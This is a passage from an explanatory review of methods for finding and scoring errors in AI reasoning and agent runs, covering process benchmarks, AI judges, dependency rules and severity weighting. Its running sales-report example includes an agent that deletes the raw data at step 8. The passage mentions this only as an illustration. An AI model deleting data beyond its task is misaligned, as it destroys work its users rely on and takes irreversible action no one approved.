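Numbering steps also helps models go back to a point before an error. When the models in the same experiment wrote their reasoning one separate step at a time, they restarted from an error-free point in 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% to 45% when they wrote continuous text and had to quote the faulty passage. Choosing a point before the error also counted as a success, since the text up to there was still correct. The reference answers came from three larger models, which all named the same step only 51% of the time, so the difference between the two formats is more reliable than the exact percentages.

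The second rule stops graders from judging a step with hindsight. Suppose the header of the sales file gave the wrong year and the agent had no way of knowing. Then it was reasonable to convert at that year's rates, and the mistake is in the file. If the header was right and the agent ignored it, step 3 is an error, even though the wrong totals look the same in both cases.

### Three conditions for an error

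Rahman and colleagues' definition of an error in agent runs follows the same rules. A step is an error only if it is a decision that changes something, is wrong on the evidence available at that point, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. An agent's thoughts and actions can both count as such decisions, but reading a file can't, and graders never judge what the environment sends back.

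The third condition is applied less strictly than it is written. Agents solved the task in almost a third of the runs that contained a mistake, so success must still have been possible after the mistake. Rahman and colleagues explain that a later step can offset an error. A more accurate wording might be that the run will fail unless the agent corrects the mistake.

### From PRM800K to ProcessBench

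The method comes from mathematics. *AutoPRM* (2024) follows Uesato and colleagues (2022) in defining a "significant error" as a step that is incorrect or that makes a correct solution impossible unless it is revised. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions, to train process reward models, which score individual steps instead of final answers. A negative label meant that a step was incorrect or unreasonable. Labelers could also mark a step as neutral, which let researchers decide later how to treat ambiguous cases.

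Labels in such collections usually end at the first error, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025). This saves work and spares the labelers from deciding what a correct deduction from a false premise is worth. It also has a statistical consequence. If each step has the same chance p of introducing an error, the chance that the first error falls at step t is

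p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹,

which is highest at step 1 and falls from there. On short solutions, a grader could therefore earn some credit by always guessing an early step.

*ProcessBench* (2024) made finding the first error a standard test. It has 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition problems, and a model must identify the earliest wrong step or say that every step is correct. A correct final answer was much less reliable evidence of correct steps on harder problems. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained a flawed step on school-level word problems, compared with 51.8% on the hardest set.

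ProcessBench's F1 differs from the F1 built on precision and recall. It is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × A(flawed) × A(flawless) / (A(flawed) + A(flawless)).

A(flawed) is the share of flawed solutions in which the grader identifies the exact step where the first error occurs, and A(flawless) is the share of flawless solutions that it passes. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. A grader that passes everything has an A(flawless) of 1 but an A(flawed) of 0, so its F1 is 0. Qwen2.5-32B, a small model, passed 98.5% of the flawless solutions to school-level problems but found the first error in only 45.9% of the flawed ones. Its F1 is 62.6%, about ten points below the ordinary average of the two scores.

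*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that in early results, specialized process reward models often did worse than general language models asked to criticize each step. Good training labels seem to matter a great deal. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which still uses the test, a model trained on automatically guessed step labels got a very low F1.

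### Six AI judges on long agent runs

Solutions in ProcessBench are short and involve no tools. Rahman and colleagues built TRAVERSE to test the same skill on agent runs. It contains 1,423 runs, with 44,341 steps in total, from SWE-bench (repairing real software), TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and BixBench (analyzing biological data). They took the software and command-line runs from existing collections of runs by Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models, and generated the science runs themselves. The software runs average 32 steps, the command-line runs 34 and the science runs 9, and the longest run has 200.

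Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run. Their kappa was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step had the first one. A third annotator settled disagreements. The researchers discarded the few runs that remained in dispute, so the benchmark leaves out the cases people found hardest to agree on.

Six AI models then read each run along with a definition of an error and returned the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if they found none. The table gives the percentage of flawed runs in which they identified that step exactly, or came within three steps of it.

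| Judge | Software: exact | Software: within 3 | Computer use: exact | Computer use: within 3 | Science: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 45.8 | 29.9 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 54.2 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 | 17.3 | 24.6 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 48.7 | 32.3 | 53.5 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9 | 31.5 | 27.7 | 46.8 | 36.8 |
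| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1 | 32.4 | 22.7 | 39.9 | 52.6 |

No judge found the exact step in more than a third of the software or computer-use runs. The science results look better, but they cover only 38 flawed runs with an average of 12 steps. All six judges are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

Part of the failure is that judges did not detect any error in some flawed runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 31.7% of the flawed software runs, so it could have located the error in at most that share. It named the right step in 23% of the runs it flagged, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

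Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a flawed run is much easier than locating the error in it, but their results suggest that the judges were not much good at detection either, except on the short science runs. The best ordinary F1 for detection (calculated from precision and recall) was 69.9% for software and 88.2% for computer use. Three quarters of the computer-use runs are flawed, so a judge that flagged every run without reading it would have an F1 of 85.7%. Flagging every software run would give 67.5%, higher than five of the six judges scored.

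### Training a small model to find errors

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own verifier, Scout, starting from an open model with 4 billion parameters. They had 2,416 software and computer-use runs with a label on every step but no explanations of the labels, so they gave the runs and labels to Gemini 3 Flash to write a step-by-step analysis of each run. They regenerated any analysis whose verdicts didn't match the labels. They first trained Scout to imitate the analyses of 1,904 of the runs.

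After imitation learning, Scout was trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote four analyses of each run, and group relative policy optimization reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The scoring rule had to be designed with some care because only about 9% of the steps were incorrect.

Demanding a perfect set of labels would give the model almost nothing to learn from. A labeler that is right about 90% of steps would get all 30 steps of a run right only 4% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. Averaging the recall on correct steps and the recall on incorrect steps has the flaw described earlier, which is why Rahman and colleagues multiply the two. Consider a run with 27 correct steps and 3 incorrect ones:

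| Labeler | Recall, correct steps | Recall, incorrect steps | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every step | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Flags every step | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Catches 1 error, wrongly flags 9 steps | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Catches 2 errors, wrongly flags 3 steps | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If the score is an average, a model that is just starting to learn and finds one real error scores no higher than a model that passes everything, so averaging doesn't reward further searching. Using the product instead gives the model that found the error a higher score.

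The product has a weakness of its own. If none of the four analyses catches an error, all four score zero and Scout learns nothing from that run. Rahman and colleagues therefore added a smaller reward for the overall verdict:

r = 0.7 × (step score) + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0).

The step score is the product for flawed runs. For flawless runs, it is 1 if Scout passes every step and 0 otherwise.

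Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges, including in runs from science, a field absent from its training data. They also used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. Besides the Terminal-Bench gain described earlier, this raised the success rate by 2.4 points on SWE-bench, to 78.0%, and by 3.1 points on BixBench, to 53.2%. On Terminal-Bench, the success rate was 90.2% with Scout and 84.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro choosing from the same attempts, a difference of about five tasks out of 89. On SWE-bench, Scout beat Gemini 3 Flash by 0.6 points, or three tasks out of 500.

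These gains don't directly test whether Scout can find the first error. To choose among runs, it scored each one by the probability that the whole run was correct, and a model could do that well without identifying where the bad runs went wrong.

### Why labeling steps well is not enough

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both skills on the same 1,000 runs, in which agents answered research questions, called software tools or handled customer requests. Human experts labeled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful (+1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1). The neutral label covers reasonable exploration that makes no progress, such as following a valid link to a missing page. After an error, steps that depend on it also get −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated.

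The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error, or correctly found no error, in only 65.8% of runs. The second figure isn't comparable with the TRAVERSE results, which cover only runs with errors.

Fan and colleagues suggest that an early mistake sets off later ones, and that seeing that the later steps are wrong is easier than finding their source. Simple arithmetic probably explains some of the gap too. To find an error at step 5, a model has to clear four steps and then flag the fifth. If it were right about each step 81.6% of the time, independently, it would get all five right 36% of the time. (Mixing up helpful and neutral steps does no harm here, so the real requirement is a little easier.)

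A model can also label most steps correctly and still often miss the first error. On the tool-calling runs, Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning labeled 77.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 40.8% of runs. GPT-5.2-Chat labeled fewer steps correctly, 71.6%, but found the first error in 58.0% of runs. Across all models, the two measures still have a correlation of 0.90.

The human labels are also somewhat uncertain. Two experts agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767, but they could see labels suggested by three AI models. When a separate group relabeled 100 runs without the suggestions, their labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions mainly made the work easier. The five-point drop could also mean that the suggestions pulled the first group towards the same answers.

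### The error that shows and the error that caused it

A grader who reads forward and stops at the first step that looks wrong may stop too late. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chain of reasoning about a ten-year-old boy with diabetes. Step 2 commits to a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 discuss genes and immune cells sensibly. Step 5 then mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is absurd because furosemide is a drug and beta cells produce insulin. An existing forward-checking method identified step 5 as the first error, although the reasoning had gone wrong at step 2.

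The PRO method checks whether the earlier text supports each step and whether that step can support the next one. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO breaks that part of the reasoning into smaller pieces and checks again. Once it finds a point where the reasoning fails, it lists up to five possible sources of the failure, rewrites each one and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. A language model then picks the most likely source.

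A grader can use later steps to find an earlier one that may be wrong. This doesn't break the rule against hindsight, because the grader still has to judge whether the earlier step was justified when the model wrote it. Step 2 wasn't justified, because nothing before it supported the claim.

PRO helps most when an error can affect many later steps. On the smallest of a series of addition puzzles, PRO scored 98.4% and the forward-checking method scored 99.4%. On the largest, PRO scored 56.5% and forward checking scored 46.6%. In medical reasoning with Qwen2.5-32B, PRO raised the share of first errors found from 27.6% to 40.0%. But searching harder for hidden causes also produces more false alarms, and the share of flawless chains passed fell from 81.8% to 71.1%. The researchers planted the medical errors, and natural ones may be harder or easier to trace.

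### The first error and the critical error

The first error in a run also may not cause its failure. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked every local error in 50 failed runs and found 381. Each run had one critical error, the earliest one responsible for the failure. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the other 331 errors. Another 6.6% went unrepaired but did no harm, as when an agent counted four search results as two and never used the number.

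Formally, a mistake is a critical error if the run would have succeeded had the agent taken a correct step there and everything afterward gone correctly. Taken literally, this definition covers almost any early mistake, since a run whose remaining steps are all correct usually succeeds. The annotators therefore also had to exclude mistakes that the agent later repaired.

People can apply this definition fairly consistently. Three annotators labeled 486 failed runs. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.91 on customer-service runs and 0.67 on programming runs, which averaged about 120 steps.

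TrajDebug, Qi and colleagues' automated method, works in three stages. First, it looks for steps that conflict with the task, the history of the run, the environment's feedback or the agent's own reasoning, and it must quote both sides of each conflict. Next, it groups errors about the same thing and drops those that had no lasting effect or that the agent repaired, unless the repair took more than half of the run. Finally, a language model chooses the critical error from those that remain.

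TrajDebug found the exact critical step 34.1% of the time on average across seven sets of runs, compared with 25.7% when the same underlying model was simply asked to find it. On the long programming runs, the rates were 24.4% and 17.4%. Most of the benefit depends on how TrajDebug handles long histories, keeping nearby steps in full and summarizing distant ones. When Qi and colleagues cut off the text instead, its average on the two newest sets fell from 38.6% to 17.6%.

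Locating the error more precisely made only a small difference to repairs. In one experiment, an agent retried its failed tasks with advice based on a diagnosis of each failure. Its average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9% with TrajDebug's diagnoses and to 87.3% with diagnoses from simple prompting. The experiment had no group that retried without advice, so some of both gains may come from having a second chance.

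### Runs with no turning point

Looking for the first error works best when that one mistake makes the run fail and correcting it would fix the rest. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how often that holds for answers to very hard questions. They turned each localized error into a separate question and asked the model four times. Only 15.6% of the errors recurred in at least two of the four attempts, so most were slips. Correcting one of the recurring errors raised the success rate of the continued answer from 6.2% to 11.1%. The gain was 23 to 24 percentage points on the easier of the two sets of questions, where the models could more often finish the reasoning correctly.

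Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of the failed runs they studied. These runs deteriorated through a series of weak decisions, none of which met the definition of an error. The share of such runs was 50% in software engineering, 43% in computer use and 28% in science.

A grader who follows the procedure correctly will report no error in such a run, even though the agent failed. The data used to train Scout has the same problem. Of its 2,416 labeled runs, 1,328 have no incorrect step, but only about 800 runs in the entire collection were both solved and free of labeled mistakes. By these counts, at least 500 of the runs labeled as correct had failed their task, and Scout would receive the full reward for reporting no error in them.

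## Deciding what the steps after an error are worth

Once a grader has found the first error, the rest of the run still needs a score. The grader can give every later step nothing, judge each step at face value, or mark down only the steps that depend on the error. In the sales run, the currency error comes at step 3, and the three rules score the next six steps like this:

| Step | Stop at first error | Face value | Dependency |
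|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Totals | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Growth rates | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Charts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Staffing check | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8. Deletes the raw data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Recommendation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Stopping at the first error suits a proof, where the conclusion depends on every step. Researchers collecting labels often stop there too. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a model that drops a pair of parentheses from a logical expression and then evaluates the altered expression correctly. The researchers considered the correctness of such later steps undefined and discarded everything after the first error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids the question by labeling the whole solution up to a given step, which counts as wrong if it contains an error.

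The score under this rule depends on the order of the work. If the agent had checked staffing before converting the currencies, it would have earned 0.3 instead of 0.2 for the same report. The rule also ignores corrections. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts a later step as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach, and as incorrect if it builds on the mistake. This matters because AI models often try a bad approach and then start again. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that its AI grader, ProofGrader, gave near-zero marks to some correct proofs because of abandoned attempts earlier in the text.

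Face-value scoring suits an overseer who wants to know what the agent can do, such as computing totals and growth rates, or which steps need their own fix. But it credits five of the six steps even though the company can use only the staffing check.

The dependency rule is better for deciding how much of the work is still usable, but it is a poor way to count mistakes. The agent loses credit for five steps because of one wrong set of exchange rates, and it would lose credit for more if it had divided the same calculations into smaller steps.

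### Error carried forward

School examiners face this problem whenever a pupil makes an early mistake in a long calculation. They usually use something close to face-value scoring, which Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* calls "error carried forward". A pupil who carries a wrong value into later working can still earn marks if that working is correct given the value. The pupil is then not penalised twice for the same mistake, but this applies only to marks that the scheme labels "e.c.f."

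Other boards call these follow-through marks. AQA's *Marking guidance Level 2 Certificate in Further Mathematics* (2024) gives an example in which students write down a matrix and multiply it by another. They get one mark for the right matrix, one for at least two correct values out of the four in the product, and one for getting all four right. A student who starts with the wrong matrix but multiplies it perfectly loses only the first mark. Another student starts with a different wrong matrix, makes a slip in the multiplication and gets one mark out of three.

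The convention has limits, mainly to stop candidates from gaining by their mistakes. Under SQA's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024), written for Scottish schools, markers must read all the working after an error but give marks for later steps only if those steps are about as difficult as the ones in the scheme, so steps that the error has made easier get no marks. Candidates who have to derive a result printed in the question normally can't get the last mark by follow-through.

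International Baccalaureate's *Mathematics applications and interpretation paper 1 TZ1 HL markscheme* (2021) is less strict about easier questions, letting examiners decide how many follow-through marks to withhold. It gives no mark for an impossible final answer, such as a probability above 1. Within one part of a question, work based on an error can earn method marks but not accuracy marks.

In the sales run, steps 4, 5 and 6 would qualify for follow-through marks because the calculations are just as hard at the wrong rates. If the agent had instead dropped every country that doesn't report in dollars, the later work would have been easier and would deserve fewer marks.

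Credit for step 9 is harder to justify. An exam only measures the candidate, but the company may act on the agent's recommendation. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) proposes that the marking scheme for a law exam state, for each criterion, whether to judge the answer against the correct law or against the candidate's own earlier decision. With a similar scheme, a grader of the sales report could judge the growth calculation against the agent's own totals and the recommendation against the true figures.

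### When AI graders forgive too much

AI graders sometimes apply error carried forward where human markers would not. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a wrong substitution as a minor numerical slip and scored the answer 4 out of 5. The human marker scored it 1, judging that the substitution invalidated both the field strength and the acceleration calculated from it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes an AI grader that identified that a student was using the wrong function but still gave 9 points more than allowed by the human marking scheme, under which the mistake invalidated the proof that followed.

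*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) gives the clearest case. A student applied Hall's theorem, a result about matching two groups, to an incorrectly defined graph. The AI grader added up credit for each item on the marking scheme without accounting for the graph being meaningless. Taking a majority vote over repeated gradings would not have helped, because the grades were all close together.

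These are individual cases, so they don't show how common the fault is. Part of the disagreement may also be about the rules. SQA tells markers to keep looking for marks even after a fundamental misunderstanding, while the human markers in these cases stopped giving credit. An AI grader needs to be told which policy to follow, and "allow error carried forward" doesn't specify that.

### AgentProcessBench's three labels

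Agents try things just to find out how their environment works, which exam candidates rarely do. This is why Fan and colleagues gave AgentProcessBench a neutral label (0) alongside those for helpful (+1) and harmful (−1) steps. An agent can get a +1 for noticing an earlier error and taking suitable action to correct it, and gets a −1 for inventing evidence or breaking a stated policy.

The neutral label, 0, keeps agents from losing credit for necessary exploration. But an agent that repeats a failed action without changing anything important usually gets a −1 instead. A false statement can also get a 0 if nothing later relies on it.

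Fan and colleagues also give −1 to steps that depend on an error, until the agent corrects it or turns to an independent subtask. They do this to make labels more consistent and to avoid crediting steps that only continue a mistake. Applied to steps 4 to 9 of the sales run, this rule gives −1, −1, −1, +1, −1 and −1. Step 7 gets +1 because it is an independent subtask. The penalty still applies to later steps that depend on the error, so step 9, which goes back to the wrong growth rates, gets −1.

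*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, uses a slightly different rule. After an error, a step that only restates or organizes what came before still counts as correct, but a step that uses the error to advance the argument, for example to rule out an answer, counts as incorrect. By that standard, the charts in step 6 might pass because they only display the growth rates, while the recommendation would still fail.

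Fan and colleagues tested whether their rule helps choose the best of eight attempts at a research question. Different AI models labeled the steps with and without the rule, and the labels helped in choosing between attempts that looked successful.

| Model labeling the steps | Success with the rule (%) | Success without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, extended reasoning | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5 | 52.8 |
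| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1 | 52.8 |

They suggest the rule helps when a model can reliably recognize which errors follow from others. But all these percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 53, so the differences are only seven, three and two questions.

The share of correct steps under this rule can also favor agents that give up. The small model Qwen3-4B solved the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to stop early on hard tasks, before it could make many dependent errors.

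### Tracing which steps depend on an error

Labelers in AgentProcessBench have to judge for themselves what depends on what. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, turned this into a procedure for mathematical solutions:

1. For each step, list its premises, meaning the smallest set of earlier steps needed to check it.
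2. Check the step for errors of its own, testing its logic against those premises only.
3. Follow the links between steps, and mark a sound step as an "accumulation error" if any of its premises is wrong.

In the sales run, step 4 relies on step 3, step 5 on step 4, and step 9 on step 5, so the error reaches the recommendation. Step 7 relies on none of these steps.

Checking each step against only its premises improved the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. GPT-4o found 94% of the premises in school-level problems and 90% in competition problems, but only 69% of the links it reported between steps and premises in the competition problems were real. A grader can miss an inherited error when a link is missing, or mark a sound step as wrong because of a false link. Newer models may do better, but links are harder to find in agent runs, where one step can affect another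 through a file or setting that neither step mentions.

### Partial credit for dependent steps

A grader can give a dependent step reduced credit instead of marking it simply right or wrong. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *PACE* for ResearchProofBench, where AI systems try to reconstruct 51 published proofs in applied mathematics. Each task has 6 to 17 checkpoints, with weights that add up to 100. A checkpoint consists of two supporting claims and a central claim that depends on them, and each claim is worth a third of the checkpoint's weight. Some checkpoints also depend on others.

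An AI reviewer grades each claim from 0 to 4. A 4 means a complete derivation, 3 a minor gap, 2 real progress with a necessary step unproved, 1 an attempt containing a mathematical error, and 0 no derivation. A program then limits the grade of any claim that relies on a weaker one:

effective grade = min(own grade, the cap set by each prerequisite).

The cap equals the prerequisite's effective grade but is never lower than 2. A claim can therefore earn half credit (2 out of 4) even if its prerequisite got 0. A claim reduced to 2 limits the next one to 2 as well, so the cap doesn't tighten along a chain.

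If a checkpoint has weight w and its claims have effective grades g₁, g₂ and g₃, the score for the task is

Q = max(0, Σ w(g₁ + g₂ + g₃)/12 − Σ d).

Here d is a deduction of 3, 10 or 30 points for each minor, major or fatal gap that the grades don't already reflect.

In a simplified example, a task has three checkpoints, A, B and C. B depends on A, and C is independent of both. The proof has an error in A's second claim and a separate minor gap. Every other step follows correctly from the steps before it.

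| Checkpoint | Weight | Own grades | Effective grades | Points at face value | Points with caps | Points if dependent claims get 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 4, 1, 4 | 4, 1, 2 | 36 | 28 | 20 |
| B | 36 | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 36 | 18 | 0 |
| C | 16 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Minor gap | | | | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Score | | | | 85 | 59 | 33 |

The capped score falls halfway between the other two because the cap is half of a full grade.

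The reviewer may not subtract more points for the error in A, because A's grade already reflects it. ProofGrader does not reliably prevent this kind of double penalty. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes cases in which a proof lost several checkpoints for one error and also received a "major error" deduction, so substantial progress earned 0 out of 7. Miao and colleagues prevent the extra deduction, but the caps still lower the grades of claims that depend on A. The error removes 12 points directly and another 26 through those claims.

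The caps also make the total sensitive to some individual grades. If the reviewer gave the flawed claim a 2, the total would be 63; with a 3, it would be 80. Of that 17-point difference, 4 points come from the claim itself and 13 from its dependents. A reviewer who can't reliably tell a minor gap from a missing step will therefore produce unstable scores.

Another problem is that a valid proof may take a different route and never need the listed claims. Miao and colleagues decide separately whether the submission proves the theorem, so that a proof can count as complete without establishing every claim on the list.

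### How errors spread and how often agents recover

These rules matter a lot in long agent runs, where errors cluster. In the software engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was about 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. In the computer use runs, the ratio was about 11.

Only part of that increase comes from inherited errors. Hard tasks produce more errors of every kind, so errors would cluster to some extent even if no step relied on another. Rahman and colleagues had an AI judge sort the errors into original and inherited ones, and the original share fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. A grader who forgives everything after the first error would miss the original errors that still occur late in a run.

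Sorting errors into original and inherited is only moderately reliable. Two AI judges agreed with a kappa of 0.64, even though they were given human labels showing which steps were wrong. Both judges were Gemini models, so they may make some of the same mistakes, and their agreement doesn't show that they were right. This uncertainty matters most for error carried forward, which penalizes new errors but not inherited ones, and less for AgentProcessBench, which gives both kinds −1.

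Rahman and colleagues count an agent as having recovered if it solved the task despite a mistake, even if the mistake turned out not to matter. The recovery rate was 30.5% overall, but 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. They attribute this difference to feedback, since failing tests reveal errors that a software agent has overlooked, but they present the comparison between fields as tentative.

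Mistakes occurred in 44% of the successful software-engineering runs and 23% of the successful computer-use runs. A grader who stopped at the first error would give many of these runs a low score even though they solved their task.

Noticing the mistake made almost no difference to whether agents recovered. In software engineering, they recovered 76% of the time whether or not they noticed it, and in computer use the rates were 18% and 16%. A grader using AgentProcessBench's rule should therefore restore credit only once the agent has fixed the mistake or stopped relying on it.

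## Weighting errors by how much harm they do

In the sales run, the agent loses credit for one step out of ten for the typo in step 10, and the same for deleting the raw data in step 8. The two errors also count equally under the rules for inherited errors, because no later step depends on either. A grader who wants the deletion to count for more needs a severity weight, a number that sets how much an error counts based on the harm it does or could do.

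Graders use such weights in three main ways. They can subtract a fixed number of points for each error, with more for serious ones. They can give every claim or step a weight, whether it is right or wrong, and report what share of the total weight is right. Or they can use a gate, which lets one serious failure override everything else. Padding an output with correct claims makes an error count for less under the second method, because each added claim increases the total weight. It doesn't change a fixed deduction of 5 points or raise a score that a gate has set to zero.

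"Harm" can mean either the severity of an error or the harm potential of a claim. Severity is the damage an error does, so a grader has to find the error before judging it. Harm potential is the damage a claim would do if it were wrong, which a grader can rate without knowing whether the claim is right. For example, an instruction to give a dog 10 milligrams of a strong drug has high harm potential whether or not the dose is right. If the right dose is 10.2 milligrams, the error is trivial, but if it is 1 milligram, the dog may die. Severity suits a grader who can compare the work with the truth, while harm potential is more useful for deciding which claims to check first.

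### Fixed deductions in translation

Translation has a long-established system of fixed deductions called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, which Lommel and colleagues introduced in 2014. An annotator marks each stretch of text that contains an error and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. The annotator doesn't choose an overall mark. The standard formula, from Freitag and colleagues (2021), computes it:

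deduction = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × punctuation errors.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) defines a minor error as a limited problem that is worth correcting but doesn't materially mislead the reader. A major error changes the meaning, for example by reversing a negation, or leaves out something essential.

Suppose one translation contains a single major error and another contains six minor ones. If a major error counts five times as much as a minor one, the first translation loses 5 points and the second loses 6, so the first ranks higher. If a major error counts ten times as much, the first loses 10 points and ranks lower. Two graders who use different ratios could therefore agree about every error in both texts and still disagree about which is better. The ratio represents how many minor errors someone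 would accept to avoid one major error, and a publisher of novels may choose a different ratio from a company that prints drug leaflets.

The total deduction also grows with the length of the text. A grader can use it to compare two translations of the same page fairly, but has to divide it by length to compare a page with a book.

### How far graders agree about severity

The labels that go into the formula are inexact. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured how well human annotators and four AI models agree. One of its test sets contains English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations, each with three independent rounds of human annotation.

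Human agreement on the MQM scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was well below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Almaghout and colleagues concede that this threshold may be unrealistic for a difficult and subjective task. But the results for individual errors don't depend on any threshold. They are reported as F1, which measures how often two annotators marked overlapping text and gave it the same severity.

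| Annotators compared | Major errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human with human | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| AI models with human | 0.31 to 0.43 | 0.12 to 0.17 |

Three of the four models came close to the human figure on major errors, but the best of them reached about half of it on minor errors. The human annotators rarely agreed even on which passages had no errors (F1 of 0.10), probably because the passages were long and a reader can nearly always find something to improve. In a larger set covering 70 language pairs, two rounds of human scores for translations into Hindi and Thai agreed about as well as chance or worse.

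The weakness on minor errors is likely to matter more over time. As translation systems improve, they make fewer major errors, so more of the difference between good systems comes from minor ones.

Stronger models than the four in that study are now available, and they may do better. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark errors in 225 translated test questions. GPT-5.2 matched their marks with an F1 of 0.55, while the other four automatic annotators scored between 0.13 and 0.28. These figures come from a different matching rule that ignores severity, so they show only that GPT-5.2 was better at finding errors, not at weighing them. AI models answering the translated questions scored about 6 to 8 percentage points lower where there was a translation error, after allowing for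 faults in the English originals.

Metzger found a more specific bias. A panel of three AI models voted on 500 English translations from Pali, the classical language of Theravada Buddhism. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labeled the same translations.

| Label | Metzger | AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 310 | 213 |
| Minor error | 99 | 170 |
| Major error | 91 | 117 |

The panel flagged 97.4% of the translations that Metzger considered wrong, but he considered only 64.5% of its flags correct. Most of the false alarms were translations that the panel labeled as minor errors. Metzger gave the same label to 69 of these 170 translations, and the published counts imply that he found 96 valid. The panel's major-error labels were more reliable. Of the 117 translations with that label, Metzger agreed on 85 and found only six valid.

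If each faulty translation counts as one error, MQM's weights would deduct 755 points using the panel's labels and 554 using Metzger's. The difference could be smaller on ordinary translations, because Metzger deliberately filled the sample with difficult cases. He was also the only human adjudicator, and several readings of a passage can be defensible.

A grader that reports too many errors can reverse a ranking. If it reports 1.7 minor errors for every real one, as the panel's total suggests, a translation with three real minor errors loses about 5 points, the same as one with a major error. A higher ratio of major to minor weights would reduce the effect of these false alarms, but a single mistaken "major" label would then distort the score more.

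### VetScore and the harm a claim could do

VetScore, the checker for AI answers to veterinary questions, uses harm potential instead of severity. After splitting an answer into claims, it asks a language model to rate each one from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm), assuming that the claim is wrong and a vet acts on it. Separately, a model judges whether the passages cited in the answer support the claim. If claim i has a harm score hᵢ, and vᵢ is 1 when the passages support it and 0 when they don't, the score is

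S = Σ hᵢᵖ vᵢ / Σ hᵢᵖ, with p = 2.426.

Kartáč and colleagues chose the exponent so that, in an answer with equal numbers of claims at all five levels, the claims rated 5 carry half of the total weight. The five weights are approximately 1, 5.4, 14.4, 28.9 and 49.6, so the first four add up to roughly the fifth. Setting the share at one half is a judgment, like the 5-to-1 ratio in MQM.

Here is an invented answer about a drug for dogs in which only the dose lacks support:

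| Claim about | Harm score | Weight | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year of a study | 1 | 1.0 | yes |
| The journal that published it | 1 | 1.0 | yes |
| How the drug tastes | 2 | 5.4 | yes |
| When appetite usually returns | 2 | 5.4 | yes |
| The dose | 5 | 49.6 | no |

Four of the five claims have support, so the plain score is 0.80. The weighted score is 12.7/62.4, or about 0.20. If the dose were the only claim with support, the plain score would be 0.20 and the weighted score about 0.80. With the harm scores as weights, without an exponent, the original answer would score 6/11, or about 0.55.

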